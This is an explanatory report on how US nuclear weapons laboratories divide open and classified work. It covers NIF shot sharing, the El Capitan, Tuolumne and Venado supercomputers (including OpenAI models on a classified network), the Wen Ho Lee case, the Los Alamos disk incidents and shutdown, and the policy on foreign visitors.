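Open users get a small share of the laser's shots, though. Discovery Science nominally gets 18 a year, and the facility was scheduling 16 for fiscal 2027, according to *NIF User Group Meeting and Discussion* (2026) by Gatu Johnson, an MIT physicist who chairs the users' group. The laser fired an average of 337 shots a year from fiscal 2020 to 2024, so Discovery Science gets about 5 percent. In 2018, LLNL put the program's share at 8 percent.

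A recent breakdown of shots across all four programs is hard to find. *National Ignition Facility*, an annual report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists 417 shots in fiscal 2016, including 165 for high-energy-density science for the stockpile and 146 for fusion. The other 106 went to all other work, including Discovery Science.

The fall from 18 shots to 16 looks like part of a wider drop rather than a decision to favor weapons work. Gatu Johnson told users to expect a drop of about 10 percent across all programs over four years, because the facility is wearing out and needs repairs. GAO found that managers had planned 380 shots in fiscal 2023 but could carry out only 311. Maintenance now takes up the middle of every week and leaves 120 hours for shots. *What's New for Users at the NIF* (Fratanduono, 2026) lists shot times of 7.75 to 15.25 hours, depending on the type of shot.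 A week therefore has room for about fifteen of the shortest shots or seven of the longest.

The open users have a stronger complaint about which shots they get. According to Gatu Johnson's slides, Discovery Science is "highly unlikely" to be allocated any ignition shots over the next few years. These shots produce more fusion energy than the laser delivers. Users can look for chances to add a measurement to another program's shot. They must also work within limits meant to protect the laser's optics. The facility has cut its maximum energy from 2.2 megajoules to 1.9 because of debris damage, and the project leaders said the damage limits restrict the science they can do.

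NNSA pays for the facility mainly to maintain warheads, so its programs have a good claim to most of the time. But the weapons program probably gets more from the open shots than one would expect from their number. One series of Discovery Science experiments studied how materials change under the pressures inside large planets, and LLNL says it also provided information about weapon materials. Outside users also suggest better instruments. In 2025 they asked for an x-ray spectrometer that could follow changes over time, and they had one by February 2026.

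### What changes for a classified shot

The laser works the same way for a classified shot, but the target and the measurements may be secret. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Classified Operations* explains that the facility can run experiments up to the Secret Restricted Data level. For these experiments, staff convert the facility and transfer control of the diagnostics, the instruments that record the shot, to a classified computer network. They do this routinely for several diagnostics. A small number can't be set up to take classified data, so weapons scientists can't use them on classified shots.

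The target's appearance must also be unclassified, because cameras help line up each target with the beams and the facility cannot handle classified images. A weapons scientist can therefore use a target whose composition or purpose is secret, but not one whose shape reveals classified information.

A laboratory can meet this rule by hiding the sample. On October 1, 2025, Livermore exposed gram-sized pieces of plutonium to an intense burst of neutrons from a fusion shot. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026) reports that some of the plutonium came from an old W87-0 pit and some from a new W87-1 pit made at Los Alamos. Staff had sealed the samples inside special hardware, mainly for safety, so a camera would have shown only a container. Livermore has published the date, the fusion yield and the source of the plutonium, but the detailed measurements are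 probably classified.

Open experiments also need review. This laser can create conditions like those in a nuclear explosion, where the properties of materials may be Restricted Data, so an uncleared student could unknowingly propose an experiment that produced classified data. Reviewers therefore assess targets and experiments beforehand to make sure that nobody can acquire classified data without the proper controls, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NIF Expert Groups and Facility Stakeholders*. Otherwise, an instrument on the open network could record classified data before anyone recognized it as classified.

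A British physicist with a Discovery Science project can visit the facility without a clearance. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore Site Access* requires him to arrange the visit in advance, show his passport and visa, and collect a badge. He may bring a laptop but needs a permit to take photographs. To enter the laser buildings, he needs approval from the laboratory and the facility manager. According to the laboratory's *NIF Physical Access*, he must also take online classes and an orientation tour, and someone must escort him until he finishes this training.

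The long wait for a foreign visitor's approval matters less for a laser shot than for a short meeting, because preparations for a shot start about 26 weeks ahead. A visiting physicist can do the paperwork while engineers review the target.

The physicist gets his results through the facility's data system. A liaison scientist, who deals with the facility for him, handles any problems with the data, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Data Access*. Getting data can be slow. In 2025 users asked for a better way to get spectroscopy data, and the facility trained three more people to transfer it in response. He can look up the approved schedule on a public website, but a more detailed version is available only inside the laboratory's network.

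Foreign scientists have a say in how the laser serves its users. Those elected to the users' committee in early 2026 included one from Imperial College London and one from AWE, which designs and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. The project leaders also praised their liaison scientists and the enthusiasm of Livermore's staff. Sharing a laser seems to bring open users and laboratory staff together more reliably than the open campus does, because outsiders have to work closely with an insider to run an experiment.

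### El Capitan and Tuolumne

Livermore's computers are easier to separate than its laser, because the laboratory can buy them in almost any size. It runs its classified machines on their own network, which only cleared users can reach. Its unclassified machines are split between the Collaboration Zone, where outside collaborators can get accounts, and the Restricted Zone, which has tighter controls. Scientists who work on both open and classified problems need separate accounts, and they can't email themselves files from the classified side.

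El Capitan, the largest classified machine, can do up to 2.79 quintillion calculations a second (2.79 exaflops), according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan*. Space.com's *World's fastest supercomputer El Capitan goes online* reported that it cost $600 million and was the fastest computer in the world when it started full operation in 2024. NNSA bought it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

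Its first users nevertheless worked on the Collaboration Zone. LeGendre and Bertsch (2025), in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*, give the dates:

- **March to May 2024:** the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, delivered the computing hardware and installed it.
- **June 2024:** administrators got access, followed by the first users.
- **October 2024:** Livermore formally accepted the machine.
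- **March 2025:** Livermore moved it to the classified network.

A new supercomputer's many faults are easier to fix on an open network. The manufacturer's engineers can log in without clearances, and error reports can go to outside programmers without a classifier checking them first. Livermore was still working with the software company Red Hat and other outside developers to adapt El Capitan's operating system, and each exchange with them would have taken longer on a classified network.

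Before the move, Livermore also had to show that at least three unclassified programs ran properly. One, Ares, simulated the fluid instability that Geoffrey Taylor had explained at wartime Los Alamos, and another simulated a wind tunnel. Ares did about four times as much work as it had on Sierra, an earlier Livermore machine, while using half as many nodes (the separate units that make up a supercomputer).

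"Open science" may be too generous a name for this period. Ares and the other two programs belong to the weapons program's computing effort, though these versions and problems were unclassified. The cosmology and climate programs in the acceptance tests were there to test the machine. Outside scientists may have gained something from those months, but Livermore's main purpose was to prepare El Capitan for classified work.

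Scientists without clearances needed something more permanent, so Livermore built them a smaller machine called Tuolumne. Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance* quotes an interview in which Bronis de Supinski, the chief technology officer of Livermore's computing center, described it as a planned unclassified system. The article put its expected speed at 10 to 15 percent of El Capitan's, or more than 0.2 exaflops. Tuolumne was still the tenth-fastest computer in the world, according to ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer*.

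ServeTheHome's reporter found Tuolumne next to El Capitan. The hall normally has a viewing window, and the laboratory let him inside with a camera, so the hardware's appearance evidently isn't much of a secret. The separation between open and classified work depends on which network each machine uses and who has an account.

Tuolumne uses the same kind of hardware and software as El Capitan, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Using El Capitan Systems* covers both machines and four smaller related ones. An uncleared postdoc can therefore write a program on Tuolumne that a cleared colleague can run on El Capitan with few changes. This makes Tuolumne more useful to the weapons program than an equally open machine of a different design would have been.

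A Livermore-led team from the three weapons laboratories has built an AI tool that can use either Tuolumne or El Capitan. It turns a designer's sketch and written request into the input for a fusion simulation. In one demonstration, it started with a hand-drawn sketch of a capsule, ran thousands of simulations and produced a new target design. The team can develop such a tool on Tuolumne and use it on El Capitan for classified problems.

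Even Tuolumne's users may face an extra review before they publish, because Livermore's computing center asks people who use unfinished software on these machines to submit their papers, talks and data first. The review seems intended to protect the software's suppliers, not nuclear secrets.

### Venado and the OpenAI models

Venado opened in April 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI. For about a year, scientists used it for unclassified research on materials, DNA, disease treatment and the reliability of power grids.

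In January 2025 Los Alamos announced an agreement to put OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* said the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related model. Venado moved to the classified network that spring. By August 28 it was running o3, a newer model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

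Los Alamos had always intended to make Venado a classified machine. Mark Chadwick, who oversees the laboratory's simulation and computing work, said in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the move to classified work "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". This suggests that open users had the machine for less time than the laboratory first planned.

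Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's announcement mentions about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories, but far fewer can use Venado, because users need a clearance, an account and a task that justifies access. Los Alamos said the planned research subjects include plutonium aging and protection against biological threats.

The case for the move is strong. Warhead designers can't type Restricted Data into an AI service on the internet, so they can use a model on secret problems only if a copy runs on a classified network. Uncleared scientists can use commercial AI services for most of their work. Los Alamos says that people across the national laboratories already use OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications.

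Los Alamos must have a copy of o3's weights on its isolated network to run the model there. The laboratory's August announcement does not explain how the weights reached the machine, whether they are encrypted when stored, or which administrators can copy them. Someone presumably carried them in on a storage device or sent them through a one-way connection. The announcement also does not say whether OpenAI's staff can see how the laboratories use the model, though they would need clearances to do so.

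A classified network is probably one of the safer places for OpenAI to keep a second copy of a model. Outsiders can't reach it over the internet, and the government has investigated everyone who uses it. But a second group of administrators could then steal the model, however good OpenAI's own security is. The model would be even more sensitive if the laboratories trained it further on secret documents, because its answers might reveal what it had learned. It is unclear whether they have done this with o3.

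A model on an isolated network also goes out of date. OpenAI can update its internet service at any time, but each new model for Venado needs another transfer and security approval. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3, and as of late 2026 it is unclear whether Venado still runs o3 or a newer model.

Open users lost Venado without an immediate replacement. In August 2025, when Venado was still the nineteenth-fastest computer in the world, Los Alamos said it planned another AI machine in 2026, dedicated to basic science. In July 2026 NNSA (2026) announced plans for two new machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, and expected their full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Vision appears to be the one meant for open science. The first server with the new processors was due that summer, but only for testing. Unless the laboratory has added another open machine in the meantime,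 its uncleared scientists will have waited at least two years for a replacement.

### Taking turns, buying two or moving one

The three arrangements put the costs on different people.

| | NIF | El Capitan and Tuolumne | Venado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Open and classified users take turns | Each side has a machine | The machine moves permanently to classified use |
| Main cost | Fewer shots for each program | A second machine and its staff | Open users lose access |
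| Delay | About 26 weeks to prepare a shot | About five months between acceptance and classified use | At least two years for an open replacement |
| Likely route for a leak | Open instruments record classified data | A cleared user moves files to the open side | An insider copies the weights |

Taking turns makes the most sense for equipment that is too expensive to duplicate. GAO reports that upgrading Livermore's laser would cost between $470 million and $1 billion, on top of about $302 million for urgent repairs. Open users can also use the cheaper Omega laser at the University of Rochester, which is much less powerful but fires about 2,000 shots a year. Livermore's reviewers sometimes tell applicants to run their experiments on a smaller laser.

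The laser can return to open work after a classified experiment because the secrets are in the data and the target, which staff can remove. Sharing a machine is still risky because staff have to get the changeover right every time. Someone could leave an instrument on the wrong network, or a reviewer could misjudge an open experiment. The changeover also takes time, though it is unclear how many of the week's 120 hours it uses.

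A computer is harder to return to open use because its memory and disks hold whatever its users were working on, and the laboratory would have to erase or destroy them. This makes it impractical for a large machine to alternate between open and classified work, which is why El Capitan and Venado moved only from open to classified use. Both moves also carried the risk that a foreign intelligence service would plant malicious software while the machine was still open, hoping it would remain after the move. The isolated network would make it hard for such software to send anything out, but the software could still corrupt results.

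Duplicate machines avoid these problems at a price that seems reasonable. Tuolumne would have cost about $60 million if it cost as much per calculation as El Capitan. It gives uncleared scientists a computer they can use for as long as it lasts, and warhead designers never have to hand over theirs. But the separation still depends on the people who use both sides. In the 1990s, Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee copied weapons files from the classified network to the open one.

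Livermore combined two of these methods by testing El Capitan in the open, moving it to classified work, and keeping Tuolumne for open users. Los Alamos could have done the same with Venado if it had bought even a small companion machine with the same chips. Uncleared scientists would have kept some of their computing power, and programmers could have tested new AI tools in the open before cleared staff used them on classified data. The extra machine would have taken money from something else, and the laboratory may have thought its open users could manage for a while with older computers.

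## Wen Ho Lee and the missing disks at Los Alamos, 1999 to 2004

Scientists who use both the open and the classified computers at a weapons laboratory have many chances to move secrets between them. Wen Ho Lee began moving secrets from one to the other at Los Alamos in 1993, and nobody noticed until 1999. Los Alamos then reported classified disks missing in 2000, 2003 and 2004. After the 2004 report, its director stopped nearly all work, including open research. Officials mostly blamed the scientists' attitude to security. In *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2011) put more of the blame on how the laboratory stored its secrets.

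### How Lee copied the files

Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, had worked since 1980 in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. He had a Q clearance and was allowed to use the classified computers.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Indictment*, Los Alamos divided its computers into four color-coded partitions. People without a clearance could use the green, or open, partition. Only people with Q clearances could use the red, or secure, partition, where they could do both classified and unclassified work. Until 1995 all four partitions shared one file archive.

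Los Alamos let files move from red to green because a weapons scientist might run an unclassified problem on the red computers, which were more powerful, and then send the results back to the open side. The scientist was responsible for checking that a file contained nothing classified and for marking it unclassified before moving it.

Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh later told the Senate how Lee had used this arrangement. As Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Statement for the Record*, explain, he usually went through four steps:

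1. He gathered classified files in a directory on the red partition, bundling many small files into one large one.
2. He saved the bundle with a typed command that labeled it unclassified.
3. He moved it to the green partition, using a computer that Los Alamos provided for such transfers.
4. He went to a colleague's computer outside X Division, which had a tape drive, and copied the bundle onto a portable tape.

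The colleague's computer could not reach the red partition, so its tape drive should not have been able to copy weapons files. But Lee had already moved the files to the green partition. He spent nearly 40 hours over 70 days copying the equivalent of 400,000 pages.

The indictment lists 19 bundles, 15 with Secret Restricted Data and 4 with Confidential Restricted Data. They held the computer codes that simulate both stages of a thermonuclear weapon, the exact dimensions of particular warheads, and data on how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. One version of a design code could run on an ordinary workstation, without a supercomputer.

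In 1995 Los Alamos split the shared archive into an open system and a secure one, on separate networks. This should have made Lee's method harder, but by 1997 the laboratory allowed staff to attach tape drives directly to secure computers, so the separation did little to stop a cleared user from copying files. That year Lee made another tape straight from the red partition. It contained newer data on nuclear tests, which would have made the earlier tapes more useful.

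The files stayed on the open system for up to six years. Anyone with Lee's user number and password, or a skilled hacker, could have reached them over the internet. The computers logged every transfer, and investigators later used the log to reconstruct what he had done, but evidently nobody had been reading it at the time. In 1986 an Energy Department inspection of one weapons laboratory had warned that users might be able to relabel a classified file and move it to the open partition undetected.

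### An espionage inquiry finds something else

The FBI began investigating Lee over a suspected leak of information about the Navy's W88 warhead, not over copied files. In 1995 a US intelligence agency obtained a Chinese document that described seven American warheads, including the W88. An Energy Department inquiry concluded in May 1996 that Lee appeared to have had the "opportunity, means and motivation" to leak the W88 information.

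Lee had already given the FBI reasons to distrust him. In 1983 he denied contacting a suspected foreign agent, and admitted it only when he learned that the FBI had proof. In 1994 he met a senior foreign weapons designer who clearly knew him, though he had never reported the acquaintance as his job required. But by December 1998 the FBI could not confirm that he had leaked anything about the W88. Reno and Freeh conceded that the FBI should have checked the Energy Department's conclusion for itself and ruled out other suspects.

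In March 1999 President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) to examine security at the laboratories. The board appointed a panel under Warren Rudman, a former senator. The panel found that private contractors and many government and military offices had held key information about the W88 since at least 1983. The espionage inquiry had nevertheless considered only bomb designers at the national laboratories.

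Los Alamos barred Lee from X Division on December 23, 1998, after he admitted unreported contacts with foreign scientists, but nobody told the laboratory's computer help desk. In January Lee asked the help desk to restore his access to X Division's computers, without mentioning why he had lost it, and the staff did so. He then deleted files, and when he noticed that they were "not going away", he called again and the help desk explained how to delete the backup copies too.

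On March 6, 1999, the New York Times reported that a Chinese-American scientist at Los Alamos had stolen weapons secrets for China. Los Alamos dismissed the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, two days later. FBI agents had meanwhile searched his office with his consent and found a one-page list of files. A physicist from X Division recognized the names as weapons files and saw that they were on the open system. The FBI discovered that Lee had copied the files there only because it was investigating him for spying for China, which it never proved.

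### Fifty-nine counts and one guilty plea

The FBI arrested Lee on December 10, 1999, and prosecutors charged him with 59 felony counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, none of them for espionage. He spent 278 days in solitary confinement awaiting trial, because the government argued that he might tell someone where missing tapes were. According to Reno and Freeh, he could meet his lawyers in a secure room for up to six hours a day, and did so on more than 90 days.

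The case then weakened. An FBI agent admitted giving incorrect testimony at the first bail hearing. Defense experts argued that much of the material was already public, though they had not seen the tapes. To prove them wrong, prosecutors would have had to reveal more nuclear secrets in open court, and the judge's rulings suggested that he would require them to do so.

On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes as unlawful retention of national defense information. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts, and Judge James Parker released Lee with no further time to serve. Parker told him, "I believe you were terribly wronged," and apologized for having ordered his detention.

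Before the plea, neither the government nor Lee's lawyers disputed that he had moved data from the secure system to an unsecured one, according to Route Fifty's *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case* (2000). The government counted ten tapes with classified data and had found three. Just before the plea, Lee disclosed that he had also made copies, so 14 or more tapes could have been missing. He said he had destroyed them.

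The FBI interviewed more than 1,000 witnesses but had "no direct evidence" that Lee had given secrets to a foreign government. Reno and Freeh pointed to circumstantial evidence: Lee had removed the classification markings from three documents, deleted files soon after an FBI interview, and collected material that his own work did not require. This is good evidence that he knew he was breaking the rules, but it doesn't show whom the tapes were for. He had also looked for jobs abroad during those years, so he may have wanted the codes for his own career.

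Sources also disagree about how much harm the tapes could have done. A Los Alamos expert testified that in the wrong hands the codes could "change the global strategic balance", but the Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the information as not classified at the time. The Justice Department has the better argument on that point, since Restricted Data is classified regardless of a file's label.

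Gusterson calls Lee a victim of racial profiling, which Reno and Freeh denied. Lee's undisclosed contacts gave the FBI reasons to investigate him unrelated to his ancestry, but those contacts do not explain why investigators looked in so few other places for the source of the W88 leak.

### Barriers, a new agency and polygraphs

The first changes were to the computers. On April 2, 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson suspended all classified computing at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia for two weeks. *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (1999) lists what the laboratories did during the suspension. They installed hardware barriers between classified and unclassified computers in the same work area, and put tamper-proof seals over hard drives. Two people now had to approve moving an unclassified file off a classified computer. The laboratories also had to start scanning outgoing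 email for classified content.

The two-person rule directly addressed Lee's method, because he alone had vouched for his files. It also made work harder for honest users, since a designer who wanted to send an unclassified result to an uncleared colleague now needed someone else to approve it.

Two weeks were not enough to fix everything. People who knew the networks kept telling the Rudman panel about gaps until shortly before it reported in June. The panel concluded that the networks were still "riddled with vulnerabilities", according to Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999).

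The panel had interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited five sites, including all three weapons laboratories. It described the Energy Department as "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst". It thought the department and the laboratories had a deeply rooted low regard for security and were sometimes hostile to it, but it was at least as critical of the department's structure. When panel members asked senior officials whom they reported to, they usually answered, "It depends." Officials had received warnings for twenty years and had repeatedly begun reforms without finishing them.

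The panel proposed moving nuclear weapons work out of the department's ordinary chain of command, either to a semi-autonomous agency inside the department or to a fully independent one like NASA. Either way, it wanted the laboratories to keep their contacts with outside scientists on unclassified research, because it thought losing those contacts would eventually harm both science and security.

In September 1999, Congress passed a law creating the National Nuclear Security Administration as a semi-autonomous agency. It began work on March 1, 2000. Gusterson lists the agency among the reactions to the disks that went missing in 2000, but Congress had created it months before they disappeared.

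Richardson also tightened checks on foreign visitors and authorized polygraph tests for scientists in sensitive programs. In a polygraph test, an examiner uses recordings of a person's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning to judge whether the answers are truthful. Some Energy Department officials resisted the tests, and the department accepted them only after the president's national security adviser and the director of central intelligence intervened.

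Lee's own tests gave reason to doubt the polygraph. On December 23, 1998, an examiner working for the Energy Department told FBI agents that Lee had passed, which led the FBI's Albuquerque office to consider closing the case. FBI specialists later studied the same charts and found his answer about espionage inconclusive at best. In February 1999 an FBI examiner tested him again and judged two of his answers deceptive. Lee later told investigators that the missing tapes were still in his office on the day of the December test.

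*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the research by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees. In one of its examples, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If examiners made the test less sensitive, so that only about 40 innocent people failed, 8 of the spies would pass.

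Polygraphs can still be useful because people who believe the machine works may reveal things. During the December test, Lee admitted that Chinese weapons scientists had approached him in 1988, which he had not disclosed before. But if a laboratory treats a pass as clearance, as the FBI nearly did, it may be worse off than if it had not tested anyone.

### The hard drives behind the copier

In the spring of 2000, two computer hard drives disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos. They held data on American and Russian warheads for an emergency team that would have to disarm a stolen bomb. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2000) reports that a laboratory team inspected the drives on April 7, the last time anyone could say for certain where they were. A large forest fire threatened the laboratory in early May.

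The drives turned up behind a copying machine a few days after the laboratory reported them missing. Gusterson writes that most people assumed a scientist had taken them to an office and failed to return them, like overdue library books. He argues that they would then have been in the office safe, where nobody would have seen the contents. That may be right, but they were found outside a safe. Somebody may have put them behind the machine to avoid admitting to having had them, and it is unclear who could have reached them while they were there.

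In response, Gusterson reports, FBI agents gave weapons scientists polygraph tests, took over their offices and got some of them out of bed at night for questioning in Albuquerque, two hours away. When Gusterson visited that summer, one of the country's most senior warhead designers was going through his secret papers one by one. A new rule required him to stamp "secret" on the second-to-last page of each report, in case the last page, which was already stamped, fell off.

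The loss also affected Lee's case, which was still awaiting trial. Reno and Freeh told the Senate that the missing drives had weakened the prosecution, because the loss might have suggested that security at Los Alamos was generally lax.

### Two disks that never existed

Los Alamos had more than 80,000 classified disks and other removable media in late 2003, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The laboratory halted some operations that December after losing track of ten disks, the Los Angeles Times reported in *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. It then moved much of the data onto secure networks and destroyed the empty media, leaving about 35,000 pieces.

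On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos reported two more classified disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Pete Nanos, a retired admiral who had run the laboratory since January 2003, stopped all work with removable classified media on July 15 and nearly all other work the next day. He told the staff that one of the "cowboys" who ignored the rules could make the University of California lose its contract to run Los Alamos. The laboratory suspended 23 employees, 19 of them over the disks, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004).

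Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted them according to risk. The dates below, from GAO, cover almost all the activities at each risk level.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | Restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | Late August to November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | October 2004 to February 2005 |

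Some critical work, such as explosive tests for warhead programs, continued throughout under special supervision. The shutdown officially ended on May 27, 2005, more than ten months after it began.

A physicist without a clearance who worked mainly at a computer would have lost about a month of work. GAO found that the shutdown had little effect on basic research in subjects such as chemistry and energy, partly because these projects rarely had firm deadlines. Some scientists used the time to write papers.

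Outside users fared worse. Los Alamos houses part of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, where researchers from around the world come to use very strong magnets. When the shutdown began, Los Alamos flew home several visiting groups, some from foreign universities. Users lost at least 135 magnet days, each being one day's use of one magnet. These visitors had no connection to classified disks, and sending them home did not help the search.

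The weapons programs had the longest delays because they did most of the high-risk work. Los Alamos could not supply Sandia with a part for neutron generators, which every nuclear weapon needs and which wear out. As a result, Sandia could not make 300 of the generators. Almost all the delayed programs had caught up by the end of September 2005, though some did so by dropping tests or leaving less time to study the results.

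Nobody knows the exact cost of the shutdown, because Los Alamos did not record the hours lost. The laboratory estimated $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) put the maximum at $370 million. GAO explains the difference with a hypothetical unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work. Once that work restarted, the laboratory would count $6,000 a day as lost, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the whole unit was back at work.

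The laboratory's estimate was too low because it left out much of the cost of management and other support. GAO calculated that including this would have raised the estimate to about $155 million. The true cost was therefore probably between $155 million and $370 million, or 8 to 19 percent of what Los Alamos spent in a year. The federal government paid for nearly all of it, though the agency moved to refuse $14.3 million. Representative Greg Walden called it "outrageous" that the university would not have to pay, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos laboratory shutdown cost up to $367 million* (2005).

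The two disks had never existed, although staff had entered bar codes for them in the inventory. The Energy Department reached this conclusion in January 2005, and the FBI agreed, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). Two employees had falsified an inventory sheet to show that the disks were there. The laboratory acknowledged in the Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* that it might have cleared up the mystery within days if the employees had reported the discrepancy.

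Nanos's decision looks bad in hindsight, but he did not know in July that the disks were imaginary. He was also responding to the laser accident and to two near-fatal electrical accidents in the year before it. Teams reviewing the laboratory during the shutdown found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, including over 400 that had to be fixed before work could restart. The scope of his decision is harder to defend, because he could have stopped work with lasers, classified disks and dangerous equipment and let people at unclassified computers continue.

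### Careless scientists or a badly designed system

By 2004 most officials attributed the problems to the laboratory's culture. Freeh had said after the Lee case that the culture at Los Alamos was not "security-conscious". The federal manager at Los Alamos told GAO that the laboratory had a culture of noncompliance and was ten years behind other Energy Department sites in working safely. Laboratory officials said staff knew the rules and had long thought them too cumbersome.

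Gusterson thinks officials blamed scientists' arrogance for what was really a storage problem. Los Alamos required scientists to keep removable disks in a central repository, but they worked on several mesas spread over 43 square miles, so someone who needed a disk every day had to travel far to return it. Livermore had no central repository and had moved much of its classified data to a diskless system that scientists reached over a secure cable. It did not have Los Alamos's problem with missing disks. Both laboratories employed weapons physicists and worked for the University of California, so a general arrogance among scientists would not explain the difference.

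This comparison is the best part of his argument, though Livermore's move was incomplete. In July 2004, the Energy Department ordered every site to stop using classified removable media and count it. Livermore reported costs of $4.7 million, the most of any site outside Los Alamos. The sites estimated their costs in different ways, but Livermore evidently still had a lot of media to count.

The Lee case also supports a structural explanation. Los Alamos let one person relabel a secret file, later allowed tape drives on classified computers, and had no reliable way to tell the help desk that a user had lost access. Lee's behavior was unusual. A weapons designer compared it to "driving 80 miles per hour in a school zone", and Gusterson reports that many colleagues were horrified. Any cultural failure was mainly among the managers who had done too little about the 1986 warning.

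A diskless system would not have kept the hard drives from going missing in 2000. Those drives had to be portable because an emergency team needs to carry its data to wherever a bomb is. A better checkout system might have shown who had the drives, but only if people used it.

Both explanations apply to the 2004 case. An inventory of 35,000 items is bound to contain mistakes, and a bar code for a nonexistent disk is a predictable one, but falsifying a record to hide it was misconduct. The crackdown after 2000, with its severe penalties for losing a disk, may have contributed to the lie by making employees more afraid to admit a mistake, though neither GAO nor Gusterson offers evidence of this.

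The safety record is harder for Gusterson to explain. In March 2005, while parts of Los Alamos were still shut, several employees took off protective equipment in a contaminated area and were exposed to airborne radioactive material. In June two others inhaled acid fumes, and one of them waited seven weeks to tell managers, despite having been in the hospital. Neither accident was related to where the laboratory kept its disks. Other sites had safety problems too. Livermore halted work in its own plutonium building in January 2005, so it isn't clear that Los Alamos's culture was unusually bad.

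The Los Alamos Study Group's *Disarmament Group Calls for Greater Openness, Accountability at New Mexico Nuclear Labs* (2004) called it "pretty lame" to stop at blaming culture. The group, which opposes the laboratory's weapons work, blamed isolation, weak oversight and too much money, and recommended more openness. It gave little evidence that openness would have prevented any of these losses. It argued more usefully that a laboratory with thousands of scientists cannot protect every secret, so the government should weigh the risk of a leak when deciding which secret programs to run.

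Los Alamos's measures to control its disks fit Gusterson's explanation better than Nanos's speech does. During the shutdown, the lab destroyed another 15,000 pieces of removable media and put the remaining 20,000 in 20 libraries, where security specialists checked them daily. It planned to reduce the number to below 5,000 by extending its classified network. These measures would help even if nobody's attitude changed.

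The government also changed the laboratory's management. The University of California had run Los Alamos alone since the 1940s, but in June 2006 a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. Gusterson thinks this made matters worse because the new company cared more about bonuses than science.

Later that year, police searching the home of a cleared subcontractor in the town of Los Alamos found classified documents and a USB drive containing classified information. GAO counts this among the laboratory's most serious security incidents of the period. Gusterson writes that after the Lee case, Los Alamos removed the floppy disk drives from its computers and that nobody could ever again copy weapons codes as Lee had. The USB drive did not necessarily hold weapons codes, but it showed that a cleared person could still carry classified files out of the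 laboratory after seven years of new barriers, retraining and a change of management.

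## Foreign scientists at the weapons laboratories

After Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee in March 1999, much of the argument in Washington was about foreign visitors, although Lee was a US citizen and no public study of the suspected leaks to China traced them to a foreign visitor. Since April 2025, most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have been barred from the nonpublic parts of the weapons laboratories. Some members of Congress want to extend the ban to all 17 Energy Department national laboratories.

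### The 1999 proposal to stop foreign visits

The three weapons laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors and assignees in 1998, according to the National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999). Assignees stayed for between 30 days and two years. About 1,824 of the visitors and assignees came from sensitive countries, those seen as proliferation or national security risks, including China and India. Laboratory staff also made about 5,799 official trips abroad that year, 1,814 of them to sensitive countries.

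The spying allegations led to proposals for a moratorium on foreign visits, but the Energy Department chose tighter checks instead. Its July 1999 rules required intelligence agencies to check the identities of certain visitors before a laboratory could admit them. The office in charge hoped to finish each check in ten days, but they were taking far longer. The department also issued new guidance on "exports" of unclassified information, a term that covers explaining technical data to a foreign colleague.

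In *Statement on Scientific Openness and National Security* (May 1999), Alberts, Wulf and Shine, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and its sister institutions, warned that new restrictions would almost certainly lead other countries to restrict American scientists in return. They also promised a quick study of the problem.

The study committee recommended "high fences around narrow areas", a phrase from a 1995 report on the department's classification policy. It wanted very strict security for a few narrowly defined subjects and much less for everything else. It argued that spies mainly want detailed weapon designs and the know-how to build them. The laboratories need outside help with other subjects, such as materials, lasers and computer science. The committee compared the laboratories to microelectronics companies, which join open research on materials but keep specific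 chip designs secret. It opposed new controls on "sensitive but unclassified" subjects because the government already had classification and export rules.

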